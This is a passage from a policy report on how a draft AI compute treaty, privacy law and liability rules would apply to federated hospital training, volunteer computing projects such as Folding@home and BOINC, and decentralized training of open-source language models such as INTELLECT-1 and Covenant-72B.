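The protections also have a gap, because the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and these copies would leave the hospital. Pati and colleagues list extracting training data from intermediate and final models as a known threat. The risk is lower if the technical body receives only the shared model, which combines many patients' data, than if it also receives each hospital's version. Secure aggregation would hide the separate versions, but the technical body might then object that it couldn't check what each hospital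 had contributed.

Changes during training would also cause delay. The brain-tumour team corrected some of the data after training had begun, because the shared model's scores had revealed problems. Under the draft, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance. A federation would need that set to include corrected records, and probably hospitals that join late or drop out.

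### What privacy law would allow

Lawmakers wrote the current privacy laws without AI inspectors in mind, so their effect on the draft's inspections is a prediction.

The main American health-privacy law, HIPAA, protects records that can identify a patient. The law no longer covers data once a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, or an expert confirms that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA therefore probably wouldn't stop the Cancer AI Alliance from showing its de-identified data to an inspector, although the alliance's contracts and ethics approvals might.

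Under HIPAA, a hospital needs the patient's permission or a legal exception to disclose identifiable records. The exception for health oversight wouldn't apply because it covers agencies that supervise health care, not AI. But HIPAA also permits disclosures that another law requires, so if Congress compelled hospitals to admit the inspectors, the hospitals could comply without asking each patient. They would have to keep a record of these disclosures for patients who asked, and the treaty's access logs could serve as that record.

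Chinese inspectors would raise a separate problem. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits American organisations' commercial deals that give Chinese companies or individuals access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the data are de-identified. The alliance has data on at least a million people. The rule exempts what federal law or an international agreement requires, so it probably wouldn't block the treaty's inspections. But American officials would have to defend giving Chinese inspectors the kind of access they now try to prevent.

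European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), letting someone consult a record counts as processing it, even if nobody makes a copy. The regulation forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a patient who agreed to medical research hasn't necessarily agreed to inspection by foreign officials. The exception for "substantial public interest" is more likely to apply, but it must be based on EU or national law, so the EU or its member states would need legislation that authorised the inspections and set safeguards for patients.

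Data that count as de-identified in the United States aren't automatically anonymous in Europe. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the records are still personal data for the hospital. They might not be personal data for an outsider who has no realistic way to identify the patients, but an inspector with access to the hospital's original files could identify them.

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations and to countries outside the EU, and European regulators generally treat remote viewing from abroad as a transfer. If inspectors used the draft's remote option to review a Munich hospital's scans from Washington or Beijing, the hospital would need legal grounds for the transfer as well as for the disclosure. Reviewing the scans in Munich would be easier to defend, but the inspectors would have to travel there.

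### The exception for medical technology

Scher and colleagues propose a way to avoid much of this. The technical body could authorise exceptions for medical technology, either by presuming approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP or by allowing larger ones under supervision. In their notes, they also list image recognition and spellcheck as too safe for the treaty to cover, so a program that outlines tumours would probably be exempt.

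Hospitals couldn't count on the exception, because the technical body would decide whether to grant it and either the United States or China could veto it. It is also unclear whether presumed approval would remove the duty to open the records. If that duty remained, hospitals would get a faster decision but no additional privacy.

An exception based on purpose is harder to apply to language models. The Johns Hopkins project has an obvious medical purpose, but it starts from a large language model, and someone could use the same training method to improve a model's programming or general reasoning. Before accepting that a large run was medical, the technical body would want to confirm that the training data were health records and not computer code. A hospital could supply token counts and summaries, but a suspicious inspector would still ask to read some of the records.

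## Folding@home and BOINC

In volunteer computing, members of the public lend their own computers to research. The scientists own the data, but the volunteers control the machines and can withdraw them at any time. The best-known project is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. BOINC, free software from the University of California, Berkeley, distributes work for 26 officially listed projects in fields from climate science to number theory. Hardly any of this work trains AI, but the draft treaty might still cover it because it defines a cluster by the speed, memory and connections of the chips, not by what they compute.

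### How volunteers' computers share the work

A volunteer installs a small program, the client, which runs at low priority and uses only spare computing power. On Folding@home, the work then goes like this:

1. The client downloads a work unit, a small piece of a simulation with a deadline. If necessary, it also downloads the scientific program that the unit needs.
2. The volunteer's computer works through the unit alone. It saves its progress regularly, so it can resume after an interruption.
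3. The client sends the result to the project's server, and the volunteer earns points.
4. The server uses the result to create new work units. If the deadline passes without a result, it gives the old unit to someone else.

Projects can't assume that the results volunteers send back are correct. Some participants in SETI@home, an early project that searched radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life, sent in invented results to earn more credit. BOINC's developers designed it partly to stop this, and its projects check results before awarding credit, often by giving the same work unit to two volunteers and comparing the answers. Folding@home normally gives each unit to only one volunteer, and withdraws a unit that has caused errors for three volunteers.

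A simulation of a protein's movement is hard to divide among thousands of computers, because each moment depends on the one before. Folding@home's researchers therefore run many short simulations from different starting shapes. They combine the results into a map of the shapes a protein can take and how likely it is to change from one to another. Then they start new simulations from the shapes they found. In 2010, they used this method to follow the folding of a small protein for 1.5 milliseconds, about a thousand times longer than earlier simulations.

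Federated averaging also relies on a central server, but every machine must download the shared model and upload its changed copy in each round. For a model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 2 gigabytes in each direction. A Folding@home volunteer never needs another volunteer's latest result, and a late work unit delays only the simulations that continue from it. A legal definition based only on machines returning results to a coordinator would cover both systems, but adding a requirement that the machines update a shared model would exclude Folding@home.

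### Size and scientific results

Folding@home had about 30,000 users in January 2020. When the pandemic began, it asked for help simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus, and at its peak that spring it had about 280,000 graphics processors. Together with volunteers' ordinary processors, they performed more than 10^18 operations per second, which no computing system had done before. Most of the newcomers have since left, and by October 2025 the network's speed had fallen to 12.9 petaFLOPS, or 12.9 × 10^15 operations per second.

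Folding@home considers protein structure prediction largely solved, thanks to AI programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and now concentrates on how proteins move. As they move, some proteins briefly open pockets that a drug could fit into. According to Penn Medicine, Folding@home simulations suggest that such pockets may make about half of a group of "undruggable" cancer-related protein structures vulnerable to drugs.

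Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports that one team found new ways to attack KRas, a protein with a prominent role in cancer, and another explained how mutations disable BRCA1, which is important in breast cancer. The project is also using protein design to target hidden pockets in Ebola proteins. All of this work could help drug designers, but none of it is a treatment yet.

BOINC had 25,314 active participants with 130,853 computers in August 2026, and its projects averaged a combined 15.2 petaFLOPS. Among those projects, Climateprediction.net, which tests climate models, has contributed to 152 papers; Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars and gravitational waves, to 47; and Rosetta@home, which predicts and designs protein structures, to 234. Rosetta@home's researchers used volunteers' computers in work that produced ten antiviral candidates against the coronavirus, and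 they also credit volunteers with contributing to a vaccine.

### "Networked to perform workloads together"

The draft treaty's phrase "networked to perform workloads together" doesn't restrict how far apart the chips can be, so volunteers' chips could count as one cluster. The treaty's limit on computing speed is equivalent to 16 H100s, or 15.8 petaFLOPS.

Folding@home publishes two figures for its speed. The "native" figure counts the operations that volunteers' hardware performs. The "x86" figure counts the operations an ordinary processor would need for the same work. It is about twice as high because such a processor needs several steps for some calculations that a graphics card does in one. The March 2020 figures in the table come from *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum in which a volunteer copied them from the statistics page.

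| Network | Speed in petaFLOPS | Compared with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, March 2020 (native) | 474 | 30 times |
| Folding@home, March 2020 (x86) | 958 | 61 times |
| Folding@home, April 2020 (x86) | 2,430 | 154 times |
| Folding@home, October 2025 (native) | 12.9 | 0.8 times |
| Folding@home, October 2025 (x86) | 24.8 | 1.6 times |
| All BOINC projects, August 2026 | 15.2 | 0.96 times |
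| Rosetta@home alone | 0.069 | 0.004 times |

In 2020, Folding@home was far above the limit by either count. Whether it is above the limit now depends on which figure the regulator uses. BOINC as a whole is just below the limit.

The comparison mixes different kinds of arithmetic. The H100's speed is for 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for most AI, whereas protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers. The treaty's formula multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a 32-bit operation counts as much as two 16-bit operations. With that adjustment, even the native figures are about 60 times the limit in March 2020 and 1.6 times the limit in October 2025.

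The treaty also adds up chips' rated speeds rather than the speeds they reach in use. Simulations rarely run a graphics card at its rated speed, so the treaty total for Folding@home would probably be higher than any figure in the table for the same date.

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is even easier to exceed. If the memory on home graphics cards counts, which the draft leaves unclear, 161 cards with 8 gigabytes each would exceed it. GPUGRID's *View breakdown by BOINC version* (2026) lists 1,754 active computers for that project, which simulates proteins on volunteers' Nvidia cards. If each computer had one 8-gigabyte card, GPUGRID would have about 14,000 gigabytes, 11 times the limit. Rosetta@home is safer because it uses ordinary processors, and its speed of 69 trillion operations per second is about 1/230 of the limit on speed.

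A large project might also meet the treaty's bandwidth condition of 25 gigabits per second. A single home connection is well below that, but Scher and colleagues add up the bandwidth between all the machines, so 2,500 homes with 10 megabits per second each would reach the limit. The project's operators could reply that volunteers' machines connect only to the server and not to one another.

It could similarly argue that the word "together" doesn't apply, since each computer finishes its own work unit without help. But the units are parts of one simulation, and the server combines them, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

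Scher and colleagues worry about private citizens assembling a cluster from loose chips, each as powerful as an H100. They clearly don't have these volunteers and their old gaming cards in mind. They could solve most of the problem by defining "together" more narrowly.

Still, a regulator would have some reason to pay attention to volunteer networks. Folding@home's client downloads new scientific programs automatically, so the people who run the server decide what the volunteers' machines compute. If the 2020 network could have trained a model at 10^18 operations per second, it would have reached the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in less than three hours and the banned size of 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. In practice, slow home connections and small memories would have made it impossible to train a large model with ordinary methods. Low-communication training makes slow connections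 less of an obstacle, but it doesn't remove the memory limit. At the network's native speed in October 2025, 10^24 FLOP would take about two and a half years.

### Treaty duties in thousands of homes

If the treaty did cover a volunteer network, most of its duties would be impossible to carry out. Every cluster has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Inspectors could do this for one volunteer's home but not for all of them. The draft also tells governments not to leave chips in too many places to monitor, and volunteer computing relies on chips that are spread out in this way.

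The register of chips would be out of date almost immediately. World Community Grid's *By project* (2026) lists 7.7 million devices registered since the BOINC project began in November 2004, or about 1,000 new ones a day. The treaty requires an updated register at least every 90 days, and this project would have added about 90,000 entries in each 90-day period. Some computers are probably registered twice, but most volunteers would still have to supply a location, a chip type and, where available, a serial number.

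A student volunteer would also have to give two weeks' notice and get the technical body's approval before selling an old graphics card, and could throw away a broken one only under supervision. Continuous on-site monitoring would mean inspectors, cameras or sensors in volunteers' homes.

Volunteers would not accept this in return for points on a website, and they could avoid it by uninstalling the client. The project could also switch off its server. Either way, the cards would no longer be working together. If the treaty were applied literally, the projects would therefore probably close or shrink until they were below the limit. To get below it, GPUGRID would have to turn away more than nine-tenths of its computers if each had an 8-gigabyte card.

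Two of the treaty's possible requirements are declaring workloads and letting the technical body rerun some of them. A project could meet both centrally, because its server already creates the work units and assigns them to volunteers, so it could supply a list and copies of the units. Some BOINC projects already run a similar check by comparing two volunteers' answers to the same unit. Rerunning a unit would confirm what the project had asked a computer to do, but not what else the computer's owner did with the machine.

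Universities have an extra reason to be careful. If a technician installed Folding@home on an undeclared server with eight H100s to use its idle time, the university could become part of a covered cluster whose other members it does not know.

### Volunteers who train neural networks

Some volunteer science is AI training, and a workload detector would be right to flag it as such. Projects therefore couldn't accurately claim an exemption on the grounds that volunteer science never involves training. MLC@Home, a BOINC project that started in 2020, asked volunteers to train thousands of small neural networks so that researchers could study how a network's parameters reflect what it has learned. GPUGRID has also sent out jobs that train software agents by reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

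Unlike federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model, MLC@Home trained a separate network on one computer in each work unit. Its traffic therefore looked like that of any other BOINC project, and a regulator who looked for training by searching for machines that exchange large updates would miss it. This hardly matters for safety, because a network that a home computer can train alone in one work unit is tiny.

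The treaty could count the compute used to train all of MLC@Home's networks together, because training thousands of networks under controlled settings looks much like a large-scale hyperparameter search. Even then, the project would have had difficulty reaching 10^22 FLOP. All of BOINC, at its August 2026 speed, would need 7.6 days of uninterrupted training to reach that total, and a project with 1% of that capacity would need about two years.

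More commonly, volunteers produce training data for AI. Folding@home's *FAH is enabling AI developments* describes BioEmu, an AI model that takes a protein's sequence and predicts a range of shapes the protein can adopt. Researchers elsewhere reused Folding@home volunteers' results for a large part of its training data. BioEmu reproduces some features of the simulations and misses others, but it uses far less computing time. *PROTEIN-DYNAMICS-MODELING* describes a Folding@home project with a group at the Freie Universität Berlin. The project's main aim from the start has been to build large AI models of protein movement.

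The volunteers' computers in such a project run simulations and don't adjust any model's parameters, so their work units are not training runs under the treaty, whatever the researchers do with the results. But Scher and colleagues include "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, the most capable ones. A model of protein movement is far from being a frontier model, and the treaty's possible exceptions for medical technology might also apply. Folding@home would still not qualify for an exemption for projects "unconnected with AI", but it would qualify for one that covered projects whose work units train no model.

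### The prosecution of David McOwen

One person has already faced prison for taking part in volunteer computing. David McOwen was a computer technician at DeKalb Technical Institute, a state college in Georgia. In 1999, while preparing the college's computers for the year 2000, he installed software on them from the non-profit distributed.net. The software used volunteers' idle computers to search for the key to a message encrypted with the RC5 algorithm, as a test of the algorithm's strength.

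*The crime of distributed computing* (Harrison, 2001) reports that over the Christmas holidays, administrators noticed unused computers exchanging data with distributed.net, about as much as one email a day. The college suspended McOwen in January 2000, and he soon resigned. In October 2001, after a long investigation, state prosecutors charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass, one for each office where he had installed the software. Each count carried up to 15 years in prison and a $50,000 fine, so the maximum sentence was 120 years.

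The prosecutors first claimed that McOwen had cost the state $415,000. They calculated this at 59 cents for every second of bandwidth the software used, or about $51,000 a day. They later abandoned the figure but still wanted him to repay the wages of staff who had removed the software from 500 computers.

The dispute was mainly about permission. A spokesman for the state's attorney general said that the college's written rules forbade unauthorised software and that supervisors had repeatedly told McOwen to stop. The spokesman added that some of the computers held students' financial information, and that whoever found the key would win $1,000. McOwen maintained that college officials had given him permission, and his lawyer had seen no such rules in the evidence.

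McOwen pleaded guilty to all eight felony counts in January 2002, according to the Georgia Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case*, 2002). The judge sentenced him to a year's probation on each count, $2,100 in restitution and 80 hours of community service somewhere he had no access to a computer. *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (Bonisteel, 2002) reported that McOwen would have no criminal record under a Georgia law for first offenders. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought McOwen could very likely have won at trial, but noted that trials are expensive and unpredictable.

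McOwen's offence was using the college's machines, so the case is weak evidence about people who lend their own. Bonisteel also reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center was publicising its part in the same contest in the month DeKalb suspended him. distributedcomputing.info's *Distributed Computing Project Politics* recounts the case and urges readers to get permission, preferably in writing, before they run such software on a computer they don't own.

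A liability rule for decentralized training would go further if it made people responsible for what their computers had helped produce. Folding@home volunteers can see which project they are working for, but few could examine the scientific program and tell whether it was training a model. They would have little to fear if the law punished only people who knew, but if it imposed liability without fault, they would have to rely entirely on the project's word. The McOwen case also suggests that a small eventual penalty may not reassure volunteers much, since McOwen spent months facing a possible 120 years in prison over software that exchanged about one email's worth of data a day.

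### What makes volunteers leave

Nobody seems to have measured how many volunteers a registration form or a legal warning would drive away. The best available evidence is how quickly participation changes for other reasons. *F@H OS Stats* shows Folding@home's speed rising tenfold in the early weeks of the pandemic. By October 2025, the x86 figure was about 1% of its April 2020 peak, although no government had restricted the project. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, another thread on the forum, a user points out that activity is also well below its 2018 level, so the end of the pandemic boom doesn't fully explain the decline.

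Volunteers leave these projects easily and would probably not stay if they had to fill in forms. Studies find that most volunteer because they want to help science, and many Folding@home volunteers have friends or relatives with the diseases it studies. They receive little beyond the satisfaction of helping, and even a small nuisance could outweigh that.

Google's app store doesn't allow an app to download and run programs that the app's developer hasn't signed. Each BOINC project has its own program, so Android users now have to get the app from BOINC's website or from F-Droid, a smaller store for open-source apps. Google's rule is a sensible protection against malicious software, but it makes joining a volunteer project harder for anyone who has never installed an app from outside the main store. There is no count of how many people gave up.

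The number of volunteers is also a poor guide to how much computing a project would lose. TeAm AnandTech, the hardware enthusiasts' team for which McOwen had been a leading contributor, now also competes on Folding@home. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), a thread on the team's forum, records 1,481 active members on the busiest day in April 2020. The version posted on another hardware forum (2026) shows only about 40 a day in January 2026, but they were earning about 900 million points a day, more than three times the team's average in December 2020. Points include bonuses for speed, so they don't measure computing exactly, but the remaining members evidently have much more powerful equipment.

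Enthusiasts like these might tolerate a simple registration better than casual users would, since they already spend time configuring hardware and tracking their scores. They are also the most likely to own enough powerful cards to attract a regulator's attention. The top contributor earned about 15% of the team's points in the first three weeks of January 2026, so losing that person would have reduced the project's computing power as much as losing several average members.

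## Open-source models trained over the internet

In some projects, strangers combine their computers to train a language model and then give it away, whereas most Folding@home volunteers run simulations. A rule against decentralized training would deliberately target these training projects. But the largest used roughly 9,000 times as much computing as the smallest is likely to need, and most participants can't control the training run they contribute to.

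### Three projects and two comparisons

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes 42 days of training on up to 112 H100s in as many as eight data centres on three continents. The machines used DiLoCo and exchanged results about every 38 minutes. Thirty contributors provided the computing, including companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but the acknowledgements identify most contributors only by online handles. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, individuals couldn't connect their own machines and had to rent H100s through Prime Intellect's platform for about $20 an hour.

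Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with at least eight Blackwell B200 chips could join its training without approval. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants, with about 17 contributing to each round on average. The project rewarded participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

CrowdGPT is a small project that aims to train a model on volunteers' computers. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, gives two parameter counts, 658 million and 502 million, but the dimensions it lists match the larger one. As of August 2026, the project had released only the random weights a model has before training. Training on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

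Covenant-72B appears to be the largest finished run of this kind. A later run, Pluralis-8B, was smaller but came closer to training by a crowd. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which lasted 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards.

The open-source project Marin is training a much larger model, using computing donated by a foundation rather than by volunteers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December 2026 as the expected end of the main training phase. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so N should be 23 billion in the formula C = 6ND.

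| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 | Compared with 10^24 | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-v1 (planned) | 658 million | 13 billion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10^19 | 190 times below | 19,000 times below | 190,000 times below |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 times above | 39 times below | 390 times below |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 6 times above | 17 times below | 170 times below |
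| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48 times above | 2 times below | 21 times below |
| Marin (planned total) | 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 times above | 2.5 times above | 4 times below |

None of these runs reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the draft treaty, INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would have needed advance approval, and Marin's run would have been illegal. Crowd-v1 would need to train on about 2.5 trillion tokens to reach the monitored threshold, more than twice as many as Covenant-72B used.

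A server with eight B200s exceeds the treaty's limit on clusters by itself, so every Covenant-72B participant would have had to register even without joining the project. INTELLECT-1's servers had eight H100s each, which is below the limit, but together they would have counted as a cluster seven times the limit. Keeping the register accurate would be impractical for a run like Pluralis-8B, in which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. That run lasted 40 days, while the treaty requires an update every 90 days.

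### Who can stop a run

These projects often call themselves "permissionless", which means that nobody has to approve a new participant, but a permissionless project can still have someone in charge. Avraham and colleagues say that their run was not decentralized and needed machines belonging to their company, Pluralis Research. They divided the model into seven consecutive parts. Contributors could work only on the middle five, while Pluralis ran the first and last parts and did all the averaging. A Pluralis program also checked each newcomer's software and assigned the newcomer to a part. Pluralis could have stopped the run by switching off its own machines.

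In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator tested whether the participants' updates improved the model and chose up to 20 updates for each round. The participants stored their updates in accounts at Cloudflare, an internet company, for the others to download. A regulator who wanted to halt the training could have gone to whoever ran the validator, or to Cloudflare. The organisers also had enough control to change the learning rate for everyone when progress slowed.

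Nous Research has moved some of this control onto a blockchain. Its *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a network coordinated by a smart contract (a program that runs on the Solana blockchain). The company calls the network "censorship-resistant". Someone can still pause a run only if the contract gives them that power. Lidin and colleagues report that at least one large Psyche run, for a model with 40 billion parameters, accepted only approved participants.

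Some developers want to remove the remaining central control. Kryś and colleagues describe a fully peer-to-peer design in which the machines verify one another's work and a new machine gets its instructions from the others. If some drop out, the rest reorganise and continue. A government could then stop the training only by reaching enough of the participants, perhaps in dozens of countries.

### Who could be liable

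No court appears to have decided who is responsible for harm from a model trained this way. At least four parties could be held responsible, and they differ in what they know and what they can stop.

| Role | What they usually know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The model's size, the data and the planned length of the run | The whole run, in the projects finished so far |
| Person lending or renting a graphics processor | The project's public description | Their own machine |
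| Author of the training software | What the software can do, but not who is using it | Only their own future work on it |
| Host of the finished weights | The files, their description and the number of downloads | Downloads from their own site |

The coordinator is the obvious party to regulate, since only the coordinator can both calculate the size of the run and end it. But coordinators may not know who is taking part. Lidin and colleagues could report only that Covenant-72B had "at least" 70 participants, because accounts on Bittensor can change owners without the project noticing.

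A person lending a processor has much less influence. When four of INTELLECT-1's twelve servers disappeared at once, the team resumed training from a saved copy of the model, so one volunteer who left for reasons of conscience would make no difference.

Contributors differ in how much they can learn about the model they help train. Everyone in Covenant-72B had a complete copy of the model and could have tested it. Pluralis-8B's contributors each had only one of the model's seven parts, so they couldn't run it. No-fault liability would make them responsible for something they could neither examine nor stop.

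Developers usually learn that a project is using their software when the public does. Licences such as MIT and Apache disclaim liability, which helps against a user who complains that the program didn't work, but they don't bind someone who was harmed by a model and never accepted the licence.

One organisation can also have several roles. Prime Intellect coordinated INTELLECT-1, wrote its software and rented out processors for it. Hugging Face contributed computing, hosts the weights and employs one of the report's co-authors. If a law protected hosts but not contributors, lawmakers would have to specify which rule applies to an organisation that is both, such as Hugging Face.

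### Tornado Cash and the liability of developers

The closest precedent for developers is Tornado Cash, a set of cryptocurrency smart contracts that mix many users' money so that outsiders can't trace payments. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. American prosecutors later alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $1 billion.

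A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, which he appealed. The judges held the developers responsible for building the software without any way to identify or investigate its users, and didn't accept that it had run on its own.

In August 2025, a US jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges.

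The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, but a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the law didn't allow sanctions on its unchangeable smart contracts, because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Besides citing the code Storm had written, his prosecutors argued that the developers knew about the criminal money, kept running the website most people used, and expected to profit. By that reasoning, someone who publishes training software and never hears from its users is fairly safe, but a coordinator who selects updates and earns fees is not. A senior Justice Department official similarly said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

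The comparison has limits. Storm's conviction depended on a law that requires money transmitters to have a licence, and there is no such licence for training a model. Prosecutors could also point to stolen money that had already passed through the contracts, while a model causes harm only if somebody later misuses it or it malfunctions. The contracts also keep working without anyone's help, but a training run ends when people withdraw their machines. In this respect, Tornado Cash is more like the finished weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

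Regulators should still worry that these cases encourage coordinators to give up control. If liability depends on control, a coordinator can reduce its liability by, for example, letting a smart contract choose the updates, which would make the run harder to stop. The Dutch approach avoids this problem because it treats the lack of controls as a reason for blame. But it would put pressure on the developer of a small hobby project to build identity checks and a shutdown mechanism, even if nobody would ever need to shut the model down.

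### The copyright safe harbour and the liability of hosts

American copyright law offers a gentler model. Since 1998, a website that stores files for its users hasn't had to pay damages for their copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions:

- It doesn't know about the infringing file, or removes it promptly after finding out.
- It doesn't profit directly from infringement that it could control.
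- It has registered a contact person for complaints.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

The site doesn't have to search for infringing files. A user who thinks a complaint is wrong can object, and the site then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Registration costs only a few dollars, so even a small site can afford it.

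A rule like the one for copyright could protect Hugging Face if somebody uploaded a model whose makers had broken a training limit, but it would be harder to apply. A record company can compare an uploaded song with the original, but nobody can tell from a file of weights whether the training was lawful or how dangerous the model is. Hugging Face would have to rely on the uploader's description or a notice from a regulator.

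Removing the file might also achieve little. When Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, the company sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but people could still get the weights through file-sharing networks. If a model were dangerous, a few remaining copies might be enough to cause the harm the law was meant to prevent.

The comparison is weakest for a run that is still in progress. Someone who lends a processor isn't storing a file for a user, and a coordinator who picks the best updates has far more control than a passive host. Mistaken notices would also do more harm. Waiting 10 to 14 business days for a file to come back irritates most uploaders, but stopping a run like INTELLECT-1 for that long would cause a delay of a third to a half of its 42 days. Many contributors might have started using their machines for other things by then.

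### How the EU treats open-source models

The EU's AI Act already has an exemption for free and open-source models, but it matters only for general-purpose models. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as the main indication that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Crowd-v1, Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 all used less than that, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models probably don't apply to them. Covenant-72B used almost five times 10^23 FLOP.

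| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model below 10^25 FLOP | Open-source model above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations and incident reports | Only if it poses systemic risk | No, unless the Commission designates it | Yes |

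To qualify, the developers have to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. They can't charge for the model, and its licence must let anyone use, change and share it, including commercially. Covenant-72B's Apache licence should qualify.

The remaining duties look manageable for a project of this kind. Covenant-72B was trained mostly on a public collection of web text, so its organisers could largely describe the data by naming the collection. The copyright policy might take more thought. Website owners in the EU can forbid the use of their text for AI training, and a project that downloads a ready-made collection relies on its compilers to have respected those objections.

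The guidelines are also fairly clear about who has to do this work. When several parties build a model together, the coordinator is usually the "provider", although the group as a whole can be. People who lend processors would therefore normally have no paperwork under the Act. A site that only hosts an uploaded model isn't a provider either. Somebody who adapts the finished model becomes a provider only after using more than about a third of the original compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well over twice what INTELLECT-1 took to train from scratch.

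From 9 December 2026, new EU rules let people harmed by defective software, including AI, claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. The rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. CrowdGPT appears to clearly qualify for that exclusion. Prime Intellect gave INTELLECT-1 away, but it also runs a business renting out processors, and a court could decide that the free model was part of that business.

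### What open-source developers have said

In July 2023, before the AI Act was final, GitHub, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and several other open-source groups asked EU lawmakers to make clear that building AI components together and posting them in public repositories wouldn't subject developers to the Act's requirements. They also wanted the duties for large models to be proportionate. The exemption gives them part of what they asked for.

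A year later, the argument in California was more directly about compute. SB 1047, a bill that preceded SB 53, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, argued in a 2024 essay that lawmakers should regulate the deployment of AI systems, not the release of models. In his view, model weights do nothing until somebody builds them into a system, and a model's developer can't guarantee how every later user will behave.

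Critics also objected that the bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down, which is impossible for weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Legislators narrowed that requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, partly because it selected models by size and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

The shutdown objection was well founded. The worry that compute thresholds would burden hobbyists was much weaker, at least for the thresholds then under discussion, since even Covenant-72B used about 200 times less compute than SB 1047's limit. That worry is justified for the draft treaty's monitored threshold, which is 10,000 times lower than SB 1047's limit.

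### Benefits and the missing off-switch

Supporters of internet training base their case mostly on who controls AI. Jaghouar and colleagues think that a few companies and governments are gaining control because only they can afford the computing. They argue that open-source developers could catch up by pooling machines around the world. They point to Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few home computers to drawing more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years because its participants earned money.

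So far, more people can use the projects' models than can help train them. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, but few people own the eight B200 GPUs needed to take part in its training. Its scores on standard tests are similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Leading models in late 2026 use about 2,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any method that works well over the internet.

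Smaller communities may have more to gain, because companies have little reason to train good models for languages with few paying customers. Volunteers have already trained a Bengali language model together. Kryś and colleagues also hope that decentralized methods could use private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, without collecting it in one place. This is plausible given what hospitals have done, but INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B don't demonstrate it, because they all learned from public text.

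The argument against such projects is that a future one might produce a dangerous model and nobody could stop it. Governments have some control even over models with public weights, because serving many users takes data-centre hardware that governments can find. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could remove that control over training and perhaps over running models. They add that people who work on decentralized AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

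The technical obstacles are also shrinking. When INTELLECT-1's machines were spread across three continents, they spent 83% of their time computing and the rest waiting for one another. The machines that trained Covenant-72B, a much larger model, spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

The existing models pose little danger because they are weak by current standards and somebody could have stopped each training run. The concern is a much larger run with no coordinator. A rule could apply only to runs with both features, which would leave out CrowdGPT.

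### What small projects would pay

An open project could report the size of a run with very little work. Its coordinator already knows the number of parameters and tokens, and Prime Intellect and Pluralis both showed their runs' progress on public dashboards. CrowdGPT could fill in a one-page form in a few minutes. A size cap for registered projects could use the same figures.

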